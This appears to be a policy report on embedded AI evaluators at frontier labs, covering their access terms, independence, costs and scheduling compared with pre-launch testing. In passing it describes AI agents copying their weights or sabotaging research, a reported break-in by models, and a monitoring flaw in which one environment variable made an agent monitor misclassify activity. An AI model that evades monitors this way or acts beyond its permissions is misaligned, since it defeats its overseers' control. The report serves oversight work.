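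In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before launch suits products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as cars and toys. A frontier model can harm people outside the company before it is released. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model. An AI agent could also pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Testing just before launch does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent harm during internal use.

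METR still thought testing before launch was likely necessary, because it can prevent harm by outside users, such as cybercrime. But METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast what a model would be able to do before training it.

The case for starting tests earlier is strongest for the risk that AI speeds up its own development. The developer is the main user of a model for that purpose, so the launch date has little effect on this risk. If a rule added four weeks of lead time before launch, the public would wait longer, but the company could still use the model for research during those weeks.

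Apollo Research said in September 2026 that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who only sends inputs to a model cannot see whether the company's monitors cover all of its agents, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo gives the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an example of what testing a final checkpoint could not have caught, since it arose much earlier in development.

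In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws found. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and more time with the model alone would not have revealed it.

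### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to pace frontier AI development. Leaders of other frontier companies made similar calls, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Starting with embedded evaluators makes sense because outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace unless someone independent can see its unreleased models.

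Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access, with desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for five things:

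- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
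- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
- Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's next announcement was vaguer than Altman's promise because the company named no partners and set no terms of access. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, that the company might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work. OpenAI made further commitments under the White House Accord of 29 September.

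On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI presented the agreements with them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### Access promised and access granted

The four agreements differ a good deal. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, and the evaluators' own statements give the following terms.

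| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its own software for analysing them | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |
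| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Both are much longer than the access windows evaluators have usually had before a launch.

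OpenAI kept the most literal part of Altman's promise, at least for Transluce, whose staff get devices and a temporary workspace at OpenAI. Their access to information falls short of the promise, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees with the most worrying information from coming forward.

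OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to. But he concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment, and hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

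The limits on publication may matter more than the limits on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce has no such way around its ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which are central to the argument for earlier testing. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could be enough to stop a dangerous project, if the committee is willing to act on them.

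### Evaluation on a calendar

An evaluator inside a company can begin an assessment or publish its results without waiting for a launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically "as an entity", rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a report on the whole industry. METR would use tests of the most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation from past progress, and information it requested from the companies.

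The first result was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies also told METR how they used these models. METR studied what the models could do, whether they were aligned, and how well the companies monitored them. It needed all three because an agent can run inside a company without permission only if it is able to, has some reason to, and gets past the monitors. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and a motive to do this.

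METR's study at Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined one company in more depth. It lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It also read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

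METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, making the later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

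*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence of acceleration than of AI's ability to do a researcher's whole job.

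METR had the staffing data and the interviews and could compare several generations of models, so the study was able to address a question that METR's short test of Opus 5.5 could not answer.

METR also used its access to check one of Anthropic's judgments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

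Regular reviews can also be much smaller. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but asked for no redactions. A review like this takes few resources and can catch weak reasoning, but it cannot show whether the facts in the company's report are right.

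Some laws already require audits or reports at regular intervals, regardless of when a developer launches a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

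### What happens between reports

Testing on a calendar schedule is disrupted less when models are released close together. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 during METR's 11 weeks at the company, but METR did not have to start again because it was measuring the company's progress rather than one model. An evaluator that stays also keeps its accounts, working software and knowledge of the company's systems, which saves set-up time on the next model.

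Embedded evaluators may also be able to study long tasks without waiting for new runs to finish. If the developer's own agents have already worked on projects for 19 days, an evaluator with access to the records can start reading them immediately, whereas a new 19-day run would take up most of a four-week lead time. The records also show how a model behaved in real work, where it had less reason to suspect a test, but they cannot replace designed tests.

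Testing on a fixed schedule can leave a new model unexamined for months. METR had access for the Frontier Risk Report in February and March, and published it on 19 May. By then, Anthropic had launched Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5. If a company launches a model on 1 April, the day after a quarterly assessment closes, the next assessment doesn't close until 30 June. If the evaluator then takes seven weeks to publish, as METR did for that report, the results come out on 18 August, 139 days after the launch. If it takes one week, as METR did after finishing at Anthropic, they come out on 7 July, still 97 days after the launch.

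METR's finding about the early-warning threshold concerned the models of 15 July and came out after a similar delay, 113 days later. An early warning is much less useful if outsiders must wait almost four months before they can dispute the company's reading of it. Embedded evaluators can tell the company what they find well before they publish, so the company may wait much less time than everyone else.

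Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it when those assumptions no longer hold. Slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, could be reviewed periodically, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly.

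AISI suggests similar triggers, including a model that beats the previous best on general benchmarks during training, a major new tool or feature, and outside research that lets users get more out of an existing model. Charnock and colleagues go further. They want evaluators inside the company continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and accept periodic reviews only as an interim arrangement. The reports would still come out on fixed dates, but the evaluators could start examining a new checkpoint as soon as it existed.

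### Independence, secrecy, cost and usable evidence

Evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to depend on it. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the clearest case. Constantin reported that Anthropic will pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but says neither exists yet.

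METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free tokens and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Both still depend on the companies for access. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part. The stated purpose is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back. Having several evaluators in each company would help, because a developer would find it harder to drop all of them than to drop one, but a legal right of access would help more.

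Developers worry that evaluators in the office may overhear confidential conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and that some may later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point to established solutions in other industries. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms at the banks they examine. In American patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's computers and cannot take copies away. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Embedded work may even be safer than remote testing with equally deep access, because the developer does not have to expose sensitive systems over the internet.

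Secrecy also limits what readers can see. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study, saying the information could speed up other developers. Apollo Research sees an advantage in such arrangements, since a third party can examine confidential details of training and publish only its conclusion. This works if readers trust the evaluator. They can't check the reasoning themselves, so the evaluator's independence matters more as more evidence is redacted.

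The work also takes a lot of staff time. Apollo's six people for four months come to 24 person-months, or about 480 person-days. If a test before launch took four people 10 business days, the same effort would cover 12 such tests. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have to take staff away from testing before launch. They expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the drawbacks, partly because incidents also use up resources. OpenAI said that an incident in July had "temporarily slowed model development".

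Another worry is that evaluators can work inside a developer's offices and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had this problem when they spent six days inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to investigate an incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant systems. They also had so many records to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

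Apollo Research proposes organising the work around specific safety claims that an evaluator can try to prove false. One of the claims it will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute this claim, but to support it, the evaluator must know that the records are complete and that its search would have found an attempt. Stating the claim in advance at least makes clear which records the evaluator needs, so it can report a refusal to provide them as a finding.

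### Whether embedded access can replace a lead time

Embedded access works better as a supplement to a lead time than as a replacement for it. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise calls embedding a complement to other kinds of outside oversight. OpenAI's first agreements concentrate on models during training and internal use, but someone still has to test the specific checkpoint released to the public together with its safeguards, including whether it would help a member of the public with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer also needs time to fix the problems testers find.

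A lead time could apply to every developer, while embedding evaluators currently depends on each company's consent. Google, Meta and xAI have no published agreement comparable to OpenAI's four. A rule that exempted companies with embedded evaluators from the lead time would have to define embedding strictly. Otherwise, a six-week pilot with a few selected models might qualify.

For long tasks, embedded access could make a short lead time much more useful. In the schedule used earlier, a 19-day run takes 25 days with set-up and review, or 44 with one repeat. An embedded evaluator could complete this work on a checkpoint from training, months before launch if necessary. When the final checkpoint arrived, the evaluator would already have working software and a result for comparison. Seven-day runs followed by three days of review would then take 10 calendar days, leaving four to spare in a lead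 time of 10 business days.

METR's early look at Mythos 5.2 resembled the first half of this plan, but METR saw a snapshot from seven weeks before launch. The plan's final comparison would show whether results from such a snapshot still held, at least for tasks of up to a week. If the two checkpoints differed only on longer tasks, the evaluator would probably miss the difference. Detecting it would require either another long run or a developer willing to stop changing the model earlier.
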